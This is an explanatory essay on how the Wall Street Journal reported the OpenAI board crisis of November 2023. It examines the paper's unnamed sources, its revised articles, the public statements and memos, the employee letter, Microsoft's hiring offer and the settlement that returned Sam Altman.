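# The Wall Street Journal's coverage of the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

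## OpenAI, the five days and the Journal's articles

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Investors and most of the staff turned against the decision, and late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. The Wall Street Journal covered the dispute as it unfolded and then published two long articles on what lay behind it. Its reporters relied mostly on sources they could not name, and for most of that time nobody knew how the dispute would end, so it helps to ask who could have known each claim and when the paper printed it.

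### A board that answered to no shareholder

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 Altman, who had just become chief executive, set up a commercial arm to raise the billions of dollars needed to train AI models. The nonprofit kept control of that arm, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*, published over the weekend after the firing, reports that the company's investors had no control over it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and owned 49% of a for-profit arm worth nearly $30 billion. The venture firm Thrive Capital was the second-largest shareholder, and other venture capitalists had been promised a share of the profits. The bylaws allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake at any one time. Altman himself had no equity, which the reporters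 thought further weakened his position with the board.

In an ordinary technology start-up, the founder owns shares and reports to a board full of investors' representatives. These directors have an obvious reason to keep a chief executive who is making them money. Altman and his co-founders deliberately built OpenAI without either feature. According to *Artificial*, The Wall Street Journal's podcast series about the company, OpenAI described the board's duty as being to humanity and not to investors. The board could therefore dismiss a commercially successful chief executive without asking Microsoft, which learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

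The article's figures need some qualification. When British and American competition regulators took an interest in the partnership in December 2023, Microsoft said it owned no part of OpenAI, so the 49% is better understood as a claim on profits than as a conventional shareholding. Some of Microsoft's money also came as computing credits, not cash. The $30 billion was an older valuation, and employees were about to sell shares in a deal that, according to the podcast, valued the company at almost $90 billion. The firing put that sale on hold.

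The board was also unusually small that autumn, because three of its nine members had left since the start of 2023 and had not been replaced: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Of the six remaining directors, three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders. Adam D'Angelo, formerly of Facebook, had co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora. Tasha McCauley held an adjunct post at the research institute Rand. Helen Toner, who had joined the board in 2021, was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

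The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. With three of the board's nine seats vacant, that took four votes instead of five. The three outsiders needed one more vote to fire Altman, and Sutskever provided it. If Altman's supporters had held at least two of the vacant seats, four votes would not have been enough.

Only four people had cast the votes, which limited what any newspaper could find out. A reporter could get the board's reasons first-hand only from those four, and one of them, Sutskever, changed sides on the Monday.

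### The reporters and what they published

Keach Hagey, Deepa Seetharaman and Berber Jin wrote most of the Journal's main articles. Tom Dotan worked with them on coverage of the weekend's negotiations and later explained Microsoft's place in the settlement. Robert McMillan wrote a profile of Sutskever and, with Seetharaman, the feature on effective altruism.

Jin, Hagey and Seetharaman had no warning of the firing, judging by what they told The Wall Street Journal's podcast. Jin was walking to a local deli for a sandwich. Hagey was in the woods with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. Seetharaman was in the foyer of her house when her father texted her the news, and she first wondered what crime Altman had committed. The reporters therefore started on Friday afternoon with the same short public statement as everybody else, and had to learn the rest from people willing to talk.

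Their first report of the firing was headlined *Sam Altman Is Out at OpenAI After Board Skirmish*, according to the notes to *OpenAI’s Weekend of Absolute Chaos*, a Wall Street Journal podcast episode in which Seetharaman went over the first few days. The notes also list a later article, *OpenAI Employees Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Between the two, the Journal published the article on the investors, by Hagey, Jin and Seetharaman with Dotan contributing, and, on Sunday, *OpenAI Leadership Hangs in Balance as Sam Altman's Counter-Rebellion Gains Steam*, by all four. Financial News in London also ran the Journal's report that the board had rejected Altman's terms and chosen Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, under the Journal's logo and the headline *Sam Altman not returning as CEO of OpenAI* (2023).

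Two longer articles followed. On Tuesday, November 21, Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin published a behind-the-scenes account of the firing and the fight over it (hereafter "the reconstruction"). The next day, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) published *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, which connected the crisis with effective altruism, a movement to do the most good per dollar or hour. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. The Journal put the article on its front page on November 24.

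After that the coverage turned to the settlement. *Larry Summers Is OpenAI's Surprise Pick to Mend Fences* profiled the former Treasury secretary who had joined the new board. Dotan presented The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Returns as CEO After New Board Takes Over*, a video of about two minutes on the formal handover and Microsoft's new position as a board observer, which can attend meetings but not vote. The podcast series came last, beginning with The Wall Street Journal's *Introducing* (2023), a three-minute trailer for a four-episode series, released on November 29. The fourth episode, on the firing, followed in early 2024, so it could include several more weeks of reporting.

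| Day (2023) | What happened | Journal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fri., Nov. 17 | The board fires Altman, removes Brockman as a director and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim CEO; Brockman quits | First report of the firing |
| Sat., Nov. 18 | Investors press for Altman's return | Hagey, Jin and Seetharaman on the investors' effort |
| Sun., Nov. 19 | Talks with Altman fail; the board names Shear interim CEO | Jin, Seetharaman, Dotan and Hagey on the talks; report of Shear's appointment, in Financial News the next day |
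| Mon., Nov. 20 | Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman jobs; most staff sign a letter threatening to follow them; Sutskever signs too | Report on the employee letter |
| Tue., Nov. 21 | Late in the evening OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman's return | McMillan's profile of Sutskever; the reconstruction |
| Nov. 22–28 | Altman and the new directors wait to take office formally | McMillan and Seetharaman on effective altruism; profile of Summers |
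| Wed., Nov. 29 | The new board takes over, Altman is chief executive again and Microsoft gains its observer | Dotan's video on the handover |

Other accounts sometimes date the settlement differently. Fortune (2023) put OpenAI's announcement early on Wednesday morning, while the Journal's podcast put it on Tuesday evening. Both are right, since it was already Wednesday in New York but still Tuesday in San Francisco. The podcast also combines two stages by listing Microsoft's non-voting role among the results of Tuesday's announcement, although Dotan's video ties it to the formal handover. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Murati as interim chief executive from November 17 to 19 and Shear from November 19 to 21, which means Shear left about a week before the new board formally sat.

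### Who "people familiar with the matter" are

Most of what the Journal reported beyond the public statements comes from "people familiar with the matter". The phrase means that the Journal knows who these people are and believes they were in a position to know, but they may not have been neutral or witnessed the events themselves. A source might have taken part in a call, heard about it from a participant, or read a memo. In this dispute, the source might have been an investor trying to reverse the firing, an employee hoping to sell shares, a friend of Altman's, or somebody close to the directors.

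The wording of the attributions sometimes narrows down who the sources were. The investors' article cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Altman was considering a return and wanted a new board if he came back. Altman had told investors so, and the people most likely to pass it on were investors or Altman's own circle, who also stood to gain if the board felt pressure. The article cites "people who heard his remarks" as its source for Altman's anger at the firing and his regret at not having managed the directors better. They must have been in touch with Altman, yet the detail hardly flatters him, so a source's closeness to one camp doesn't reliably predict what they will disclose. The only source for the board's side is a "person familiar with the board", who stood by the official explanation and declined to offer examples.

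That imbalance was partly the board's own doing. Hagey said on The Wall Street Journal's podcast that the directors went quiet after their statement, leaving wealthy backers' loud voices to dominate. She was explaining why Altman's supporters thought they could get him reinstated, but silence also limits a newsroom on deadline, which can quote only people who will talk to it. The podcast describes the reporters' sources as dozens of people, including current and former employees, investors, and Altman's friends and former colleagues. Most of them had reason to want Altman back, or at least the company to stay intact, though the former colleagues included some of his critics.

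### Articles that changed after publication

News sites update a running story at the same web address. Reporters add and cut paragraphs and change the headline, so a reader who opens the page later sees only the latest version.

The article on the investors combines text written on different days. One sentence mentions "the whiplash of the past 24 hours", which fits Saturday, the day after the firing. A few paragraphs earlier, the person familiar with the board is speaking "on Sunday". An internet archive captured the page at about 3:30 p.m. on Saturday, San Francisco time, so the Sunday passage must have been added later. The article also introduces a message from the chief operating officer as "a separate note" to employees, but mentions no other note. An editor probably cut the first one. The article ends by saying that board members "couldn't be reached for comment", even though it includes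 a source who speaks for the board's position. That line may be left over from Saturday, or the source may not have been a director.

Anyone who cites this article as what the Journal knew on November 18 will therefore credit the paper with a board-side response that it got a day later. The surviving text also lacks anything the paper printed on Saturday and then removed, though quotations in other outlets are some help in recovering it. The Irish news site The Journal, which is unconnected with the New York paper, quoted the article that weekend in *Investors in OpenAI seek return of fired CEO, US media report* (2023) and pointed out that its sources were unnamed. The words it quoted, that investors "are making efforts to bring back Sam Altman", match the surviving copy almost exactly, so at least the central claim was unchanged by the rewriting.

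The Journal also changed headlines. The web address of the Summers profile still contains the words "chart path forward", but the headline now has "mend fences". The reconstruction was recorded at one address under two titles, *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI*, dated November 21, and *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Showdown at OpenAI*, dated November 22. An archive captured that page at 4:26 on Tuesday afternoon in San Francisco, several hours before OpenAI announced the agreement. Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin had written their account while Altman was still out of a job, and by the next morning "ouster" no longer described everything that had happened.

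## What the Journal reported from public statements and company memos

Much of the Journal's story came from unnamed sources, but each stage of the five-day crisis also produced an on-the-record statement, such as a blog post, a memo to staff or a television interview. Other newsrooms obtained most of the same texts, so a reader can check the Journal's quotations against theirs. These statements are good evidence of what the people making them wanted staff, investors or the public to believe, but weaker evidence of why the board acted, because nearly all of those people were also bargaining over the outcome.

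### The board's stated reasons

OpenAI (2023) published the board's announcement on its website on the Friday. The directors wrote that after "a deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They did not say what he had not been candid about or when the review began.

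The directors were also vague about Brockman. They wrote that he would step down as chairman and keep his job at the company. Only their list of the remaining directors, which left him out, showed that he had also lost his board seat. Brockman quit that day and gave his own account on X, which CBS News' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman 3 days after OpenAI fired him as CEO* summarised. He wrote that Sutskever had fired Altman in a video meeting and had told Brockman about the board seat in a separate call soon afterwards. The Journal's later description of the firing therefore had a named source for its outline, although Brockman was not on the first call and must have heard about it from someone who was.

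On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to the staff. Reporters at Axios (*No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says*, 2023) and Reuters (*OpenAI CEO's ouster was over "breakdown of communications," not "malfeasance"*, 2023) also saw the memo. The Wall Street Journal quoted it near the end of the article on the investors and said that Lightcap "appeared to temper the board's tone". That is fair, but the Journal's reporters did not discuss how Lightcap, who was not a director, could know the board's reasons. By Sunday he was one of the executives negotiating for Altman's return.

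The directors wrote to staff late on Sunday, after choosing Shear. *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI* (Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin, 2023) quoted several lines of the memo. The New York Times also had the memo, and DW's *Ousted OpenAI chief Sam Altman to join Microsoft* quoted a line in which the directors called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Shear posted a statement on X when he took the job.

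| Statement | Reason given | Causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Board's post, Friday | Altman was "not consistently candid" with the directors | None |
| Lightcap's note, Saturday | "A breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" | Malfeasance; anything to do with financial, business, safety, or security and privacy practices |
| Board's memo, Sunday night | Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency undermined the board's supervision of the company; "a governance issue" | Product safety or security; the pace of development; OpenAI's finances |
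| Shear's post, Monday | None, except that it was "completely different" from safety | Any specific disagreement on safety |

Lightcap cleared Altman of malfeasance, but the directors did not do so in the passages that newspapers quoted. They did say that the pace of development was not the reason for the firing, a point Lightcap had not addressed. This was hard to reconcile with the Journal's article on the investors. The reporters wrote there that the exact reason "couldn't be determined", but in the next sentence they described weeks of tension over OpenAI's rapid commercial expansion, which some directors thought violated the company's charter. Most readers would have taken these tensions as the reason.

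Both accounts can be true. New Street Research, a Wall Street firm that CBS News quoted, guessed on Monday that Altman's push for more advanced products had led to decisions about which the board was not fully informed. In that case, the directors would have fired Altman for withholding information about the pace of the business. The firm offered no evidence, but the Sunday memo rules out so little that this explanation remains possible.

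Ruling out causes such as safety and finances was also convenient for OpenAI. The Journal reported that some corporate customers were already looking for alternatives, and a board that blamed either would have given them another reason to leave. But OpenAI repeated the list in nearly the same words when it later summarised the findings of an outside investigation.

None of the four statements gives an example of what Altman had said or withheld, and other outlets also failed to get one. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* described the story as just as confusing after the weekend as it had been on Friday. Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said on television that the board had told him of nothing Altman did "other than some breakdown in communications", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Signals Willingness to Have Altman Rejoin OpenAI* (2023).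 His phrase was close to the one Lightcap had used on Saturday, so on Monday he could add nothing to the explanation newspapers had already reported.

### Murati, then Shear

In Friday's post, the directors called Murati "uniquely qualified" to be interim CEO and said they expected a "seamless transition" while they searched for a permanent successor. The Journal reported that the next day she reposted Altman's message of love for the OpenAI team with a heart. Metz (2023) writes in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that she "moved to re-hire Altman". The board replaced her on Sunday night. The sequence suggests that her support for Altman was the reason, but the directors did not explain the decision in the lines of the Sunday memo that the Journal printed.

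The Information, a technology news site, first reported Shear's appointment, based on what Sutskever had told the staff. DW credited it with the report, as did *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023), a Fortune story time-stamped 11:55 p.m. New York time. *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won't Return*, by Efrati of The Information, reported that dozens of people immediately responded by announcing internally that they were leaving.

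The Journal attributed Shear's appointment to the failure of the talks over Altman's return. In the version that Financial News carried, the board had "opted not to agree to the proposed terms of his reinstatement", and Altman had suggested several well-known technology executives to lead a new board. Fox Business' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman after OpenAI board decides to not reinstate him* also cited the Journal's reporting that Altman's demand that the current directors resign had largely ended his bid, and that Murati would stay on as chief technology officer. Shear soon confirmed his appointment on X, but the explanation for it depended on private talks.

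Shear wrote that the board had called him that day and that he accepted after a few hours' thought, having first "checked on the reasoning behind the change". He can hardly have checked thoroughly, because The Verge's *Sam Altman is still trying to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported on Monday, from people familiar with the situation, that he had so far failed to get the board's detailed reasons in writing. He had promised the staff an independent investigator and a full report, and according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* he threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing. His public denial that safety was the cause therefore repeats what the directors told him without independently confirming it.

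Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin introduced Shear as "a vocal proponent of a slower approach to developing AI", shortly before quoting the memo in which the board denied that pace was the issue. They left out Shear's statement that he would not have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". Without it, a reader could easily conclude from the directors' choice of successor that pace had been the issue.

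### Microsoft's announced hire

Minutes before midnight on Sunday in San Francisco, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join his company. Reports differ on the day because it was almost 3 a.m. on Monday in the east (Michigan Public, 2023). In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) wrote that the two men, "together with colleagues", would lead a new advanced AI research team. He also promised to keep working with OpenAI and said he looked forward to getting to know Shear. According to IT Business' *Microsoft hires Altman, Brockman to head new AI unit*, Nadella then addressed Altman as "CEO of this new group", and Brockman named three OpenAI researchers who were also joining.

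Nadella had written about the hire in the future tense, though many headlines on Monday treated it as complete. Altman's public reply was only that "the mission continues". The Verge reported that he and Brockman were still willing to return to OpenAI if the directors who had removed them left, and that Altman did not yet appear in Microsoft's staff directory. Its sources called the announcement a "holding pattern" that Microsoft had needed before the stock market opened on Monday. CNN's *Microsoft CEO doesn't dismiss possibility of Sam Altman returning to OpenAI* (2023) noted that Microsoft's shares closed that day at a record high.

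Nadella confirmed in interviews that afternoon that it was still undecided whether Altman and the staff would come to Microsoft. Asked about it on the business channel CNBC, he left the choice to them and to OpenAI. "I'm open to both options," he said, in an interview that NBC New York (2023) also carried. CNN reported that he told another interviewer he wanted Altman and Brockman to have a good home "if they're not going to be at OpenAI". He insisted only that OpenAI's governance had to change.

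Altman later described Sunday night in firmer terms. In a message on Microsoft's page, he wrote "when i decided to join msft on sun evening", so he may well have meant to go. But he could still decline the offer. Having it helped him because the board could no longer assume that firing him would keep him away from OpenAI's researchers.

In their reconstruction, Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin wrote on Tuesday that it was still unsettled where Altman would work. They reported Nadella's CNBC remarks and described a floor of LinkedIn's San Francisco office that Microsoft had fitted out with laptops and AI chips for OpenAI's staff, none of whom had moved in.

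### The employee letter

Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's employees another place to work, and within hours they used it to press the board in a letter. The Information (2023) logged Nadella's announcement at 12:17 a.m. on Monday, San Francisco time, and the letter at 6:49 a.m. The signers told the directors that their conduct had shown they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They demanded that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, that all the current directors then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return. The Journal's reconstruction names Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, the former OpenAI director, as examples of the people they wanted.

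Otherwise, the signers wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman. Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, quoted that line and the one that made the threat credible: "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Nadella's post had mentioned colleagues without specifying who, so at first the public had only the signers' word that there were jobs for everyone. On Tuesday, The Verge reported that Microsoft had officially made the offer public.

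The number of signatures rose throughout Monday, so newspapers reported different totals. Wired's first version, in Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*, had 490. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) gave about 500, besides Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap. The Journal's first figure, as PYMNTS relayed it, was more than 500 of 770 employees, or about two-thirds. Zahn reported nearly 600. Wired then raised its count to more than 730 in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023), and the Journal's reconstruction gave more than 700. The highest figure, 747 by the end of Monday, or 97% of the staff, comes from a Financial Times article that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*.

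These figures count people willing to sign, and nobody found out how many would have left. Employees who had been about to sell shares had a financial interest in the old management's return. The directors apparently doubted the threat at first, since the Financial Times reported that they were ready to test it. Altman later wrote that OpenAI had not lost "a single employee", which is true only if you don't count the people who resigned and came back. In the same message, he thanked three researchers, whom Brockman had named, for rejoining.

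On Sunday night, Sutskever told the staff that Altman would not return. By Monday morning he had signed a letter demanding that every director resign, including himself, and had posted on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company.

The Journal quoted the post in full. Sutskever said he regretted taking part and mentioned harm to the company, but he did not withdraw the charge that Altman had been less than candid. The Irish Times pointed out that he also did not announce he was leaving the board. His reversal left three directors opposed to Altman. The Verge calculated that two of them would have to change their minds, because Sutskever and one other would only have tied the vote. Sutskever later explained his reasons more fully under oath.

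### The terms of Altman's return

OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that it had "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive with a new initial board. Taylor would chair the board, and Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo would be the other members. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* that the company was still working out the details, and it was unclear whether the nonprofit structure would change. Shear said he was "deeply pleased" after about 72 hours of work.

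The staff got most of what they had asked for. Altman and Brockman returned, and Taylor and Summers joined the board from outside the company. But D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman got one on the initial board. Altman also agreed to an internal investigation of the conduct that had led the board to remove him, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Sam Altman agrees to internal investigation after return to OpenAI* (Swastik, 2023). The agreement did not settle whether the board's original complaint was justified.

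On November 29, when the new arrangement took effect, Altman and Taylor published messages to the staff. They confirmed that Altman was chief executive, that Murati was chief technology officer again and that Sutskever had left the board, though he and the company were discussing how he could keep working there. Taylor promised an independent committee to oversee a review of what had happened. On December 8, he reported that he and Summers made up the committee and had hired the law firm WilmerHale. Neither man had voted on the firing, but both had helped during the crisis, and Altman thanked them by name in his November 29 message.

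Microsoft received the board observer's seat that Dotan explained in the Journal's video. Nadella had complained on Bloomberg's television channel that "surprises are bad", and an observer could hear what the directors were discussing. But the seat did not guarantee Microsoft advance warning, because the bylaws under which the board fired Altman did not require the directors to hold a meeting. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, and Apple did not take the observer's seat it had reportedly been about to get.

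## What the Journal reported from unnamed sources

Nobody involved would say publicly what Altman had not been candid about, so the Journal's reporters tried to find out from sources they almost never named.

### The investors' campaign

On Saturday The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Thrive Capital were helping to organise Altman's return, with the support of other investors. AllSides' *OpenAI investors reportedly trying to reinstate former CEO Sam Altman* (2023) summarised the report the same day and mentioned both firms, so that part of the article predates the Sunday additions. (The summary also shrank Microsoft's $13 billion to $13 million.)

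The claim was true, though it also served the investors and Altman's circle, who were its most likely sources. Vinod Khosla, who became OpenAI's first venture investor with $50 million, later discussed it on the record on The Wall Street Journal's podcast. He had texted Altman his support as soon as he heard the news, and within 24 hours he was sure that "there was a kooky board that was doing kooky things". At that point he knew only what the board had announced and what Altman had told him. By Monday some investors were also considering going to court, according to unnamed sources in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023).

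Altman's demand for a new board and governance structure was an opening position, since he eventually returned under a board that still included D'Angelo. He was also planning to start a company with former OpenAI employees, including some who had just resigned in protest. The Journal's sources expected him to choose between the two as soon as that weekend, which a director reading the article would have seen as a deadline. The Journal's later reporting suggests that the plan for a new company was real, but that the Saturday article was incomplete, because Altman had by then discussed a third option with Microsoft.

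Altman angrily complained to associates that he had not ensured the directors' loyalty. If anything, this helps the board's case, since the directors' job was to supervise him. He also told friends it was ridiculous that the major shareholders had no say in how OpenAI was governed. Investors would have been glad to repeat that complaint, but Altman himself used to point out that the board could fire him.

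### From the video call to the lobby

Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin based their reconstruction, *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman’s Wild Ouster From OpenAI*, on interviews with more than a dozen insiders and people around the company. They tell the events as one continuous story, but some scenes had five witnesses and others had hundreds.

Only Altman and the four directors were on the video call at noon on Friday. Altman joined from his Las Vegas hotel room. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would be out soon, but gave no explanation. Shortly afterwards Altman was locked out of his computer. The reporters tell all this from Altman's point of view, so the account probably came from him or from someone he told. Business Insider's *Sam Altman was at the F1 race in Las Vegas* (2023) repeated the scene, citing the Journal, so it adds no evidence. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's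 later *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* matches the Journal on the hotel and the call, and adds that Altman had arranged to meet Sutskever and was surprised to see the three outside directors.

At 2 p.m. Murati and Sutskever met with all staff, who asked dozens of questions, many of them versions of "what did Sam do?" When one employee asked whether they would ever find out, Sutskever answered, "No." This exchange is among the most reliable details in the article because so many people heard it. On the podcast, Hagey evidently paraphrased his answer as "no, you're never going to find out".

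The executives then told Sutskever that they needed more detail and insisted that the other directors join a video call. For about 40 minutes they pressed the directors for examples of Altman's lack of candour. The directors refused, citing legal reasons, but agreed to consult their lawyer. A few hours later they returned and said that Altman wasn't candid and often got his way, but that he had been so deft they couldn't give a specific example.

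The Journal attributes this last remark more narrowly, to "the people familiar with the executives". It is the most embarrassing line about the board in the article, and it came from the side arguing with the board. It also fits badly with the first excuse, because directors with no example to give don't need legal reasons for withholding one. The podcast later reported that Sutskever had brought the other directors a list of roughly 20 incidents. The directors probably had examples and would not share them, though they may well have made the clumsy excuse that the executives remembered.

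Meanwhile, Altman was on the phone to Nadella. According to people familiar with their conversation, they discussed how to reverse the firing and began to plan a fallback in which Altman would bring his top researchers to a new division at Microsoft. This account must have come from Altman's or Nadella's side. If it is right, the job offer Nadella announced late on Sunday had been in preparation for two days. A person familiar with Nadella's thinking told the reporters that Microsoft would still rather have Altman back at OpenAI.

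Altman flew home that day, and on Saturday his house on Russian Hill in San Francisco filled with OpenAI employees planning his return. Murati, whom the board had just put in charge of the company, was among them. The reporters wrote that the group began to use X "in a coordinated fashion", starting with a message from Altman that dozens of employees reposted with hearts. This detail makes the show of affection look less spontaneous, so the source was either indiscreet or not wholly on Altman's side. The reconstruction quotes the message as "i love openai employees so much", while the Journal's article on the investors quotes it as "i love the openai team so much". At least one of the two misquotes a public post, and readers cannot check the quotations from private calls.

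On Sunday Altman came to the office on a guest pass, and he, Brockman, Murati, Lightcap, the strategy chief Jason Kwon and other executives bargained with the board all day. Both sides approved of Bret Taylor as a new director. According to people familiar with the matter, the sticking point was Altman's wish to return as chief executive, although he also wanted the current directors out. But that weekend, *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) attributed the deadlock to the makeup and role of the board, and the Journal's own report on Shear's appointment had stressed Altman's demand for resignations. If the directors were already discussing their successors, though, Altman's return may well have been the harder issue.

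When Shear called a staff meeting that night, several employees answered the invitation with middle-finger emojis, according to one person familiar with the matter. Fewer than a dozen people attended, and about 200 who had waited all day for news left the building. In the lobby, Brockman's wife, Anna, cried and pleaded with Sutskever to reconsider. He had officiated at the couple's wedding in OpenAI's offices in 2019. The Journal reported that he reconsidered shortly after her plea.

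Plenty of people could have seen the plea in the lobby, but they couldn't have known from watching why Sutskever changed his mind. The podcast also reports that employees were bombarding him with messages, and he later testified that he had feared OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. His lawyer told the podcast's makers that some accounts of his actions were inaccurate, but did not say which.

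### The reported questions from prosecutors

On the Friday call, the executives also told the directors that regulators and law enforcement, such as the US attorney's office in Manhattan, were asking them about Altman's alleged lack of candour. They argued that the truth would come out anyway, so the board might as well explain itself.

The Journal therefore had this claim third-hand, from people describing what executives had told directors about officials' questions. The executives were using the claim to win an argument. The Journal quoted no official and did not describe the questions. They would have had to arrive within hours, because the staff meeting began after 5 p.m. on a Friday in New York.

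In February 2024 the Journal reported that a different agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had opened a formal inquiry into whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. According to *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, an extract published by the American Bankruptcy Institute, the SEC had sent OpenAI a subpoena in December seeking records from current and former officials and directors, and had asked some senior officials to preserve documents. Some of the Journal's sources called the inquiry a predictable response to the board's statement. One said the SEC had not pointed to any specific statement by Altman that it considered misleading.

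Quartz reported this as the SEC being "unable to" point to one, which is a stronger claim, because investigators don't have to tell a company what they have found. Quartz also wrote that the Journal had reported in November that prosecutors questioned the executives, but left out that this came from the executives themselves. The subpoena makes the executives' claim more believable, but it was part of a civil investigation and does not confirm that anyone from the prosecutor's office called on November 17.

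### What the board's side told the Journal

People familiar with the board's thinking said that no single incident had led to the firing. They said the directors had slowly lost trust in Altman, to the point where they felt they had to double-check nearly everything he told them. In the article on the investors, a person familiar with the board had said much the same on Sunday. The two articles may share a source, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

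An explanation of this kind is difficult to refute, but it is also hard to believe without examples. Altman's defenders told the Journal that they knew of no episode that would justify the firing. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who did not attend board meetings could not know everything Altman had told the directors or left out.

One concern from the board's side was more definite. Altman had a growing list of outside AI ventures, and the directors wondered how these might use OpenAI's technology or intellectual property. The reconstruction doesn't identify any of them. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), Altman was reportedly trying to raise money for a computer chip company just before his removal. OpenAI was an obvious customer for such chips, so a board could reasonably ask what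 he was promising investors. The Journal's sources did not claim that he had hidden the fundraising.

### Toner's remark and Toner's paper

The Journal reported, without giving a source, that when executives warned over the weekend that the board's actions could bring the company down, Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." The employee letter attributed nearly the same words to the board as a whole. The executives who heard the remark signed that letter, so they may be the source of both accounts.

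Toner did not disown the remark. She told the Journal in December that she had been disputing a company lawyer's claim that the directors would breach their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart. The quotation is therefore accurate, but without that context it reads as indifference to the company's fate. The remark was defensible as a statement about OpenAI's structure, given whom the board was meant to serve.

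The dispute over Toner's paper had begun in October. She and her co-authors praised Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI researchers had founded after clashes over safety. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a comparable product. They contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Altman told Toner that she had harmed OpenAI. She told the board that she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased things better.

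Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin left out what reportedly followed, which is more important. CJR, drawing on reports in The New York Times and elsewhere, wrote that Altman then allegedly tried to get Toner off the board, and that she and Sutskever reportedly used the attempt as evidence against him. The podcast later added that Altman had misrepresented another director's view while lobbying for Toner's removal. A chief executive may fairly object to a director's article, but misleading directors about one another to remove her is much closer to the board's charge about candour.

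The reconstruction reports that two days before the firing, OpenAI's leaders discussed, in a Slack channel that included Sutskever, their worry that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". A senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the reporters explained as distancing OpenAI from the movement.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows AI closely, fairly objected that the Journal had left out the rest of the conversation. The quoted words could come from a discussion about removing Toner, the start of a purge of everyone connected with the movement, or ordinary talk about public relations. Branwen nevertheless built a theory on them, in which Sutskever turned against Altman after reading the channel on November 15. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's account contradicts this theory, because it says Sutskever and the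 three outside directors had been talking behind Altman's back for months.

### Effective altruism as the explanation

The reconstruction contained hints about effective altruism, and the next day McMillan and Seetharaman, who had interviewed more than 50 people, made it the main explanation. The idea was already circulating. On Monday morning, *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) had likened the crisis to the collapse a year earlier of a start-up founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, whom a jury had convicted of fraud at the beginning of November. The Journal's headline at first mentioned only "a fervent belief", but by November 24 the article was online as *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023).

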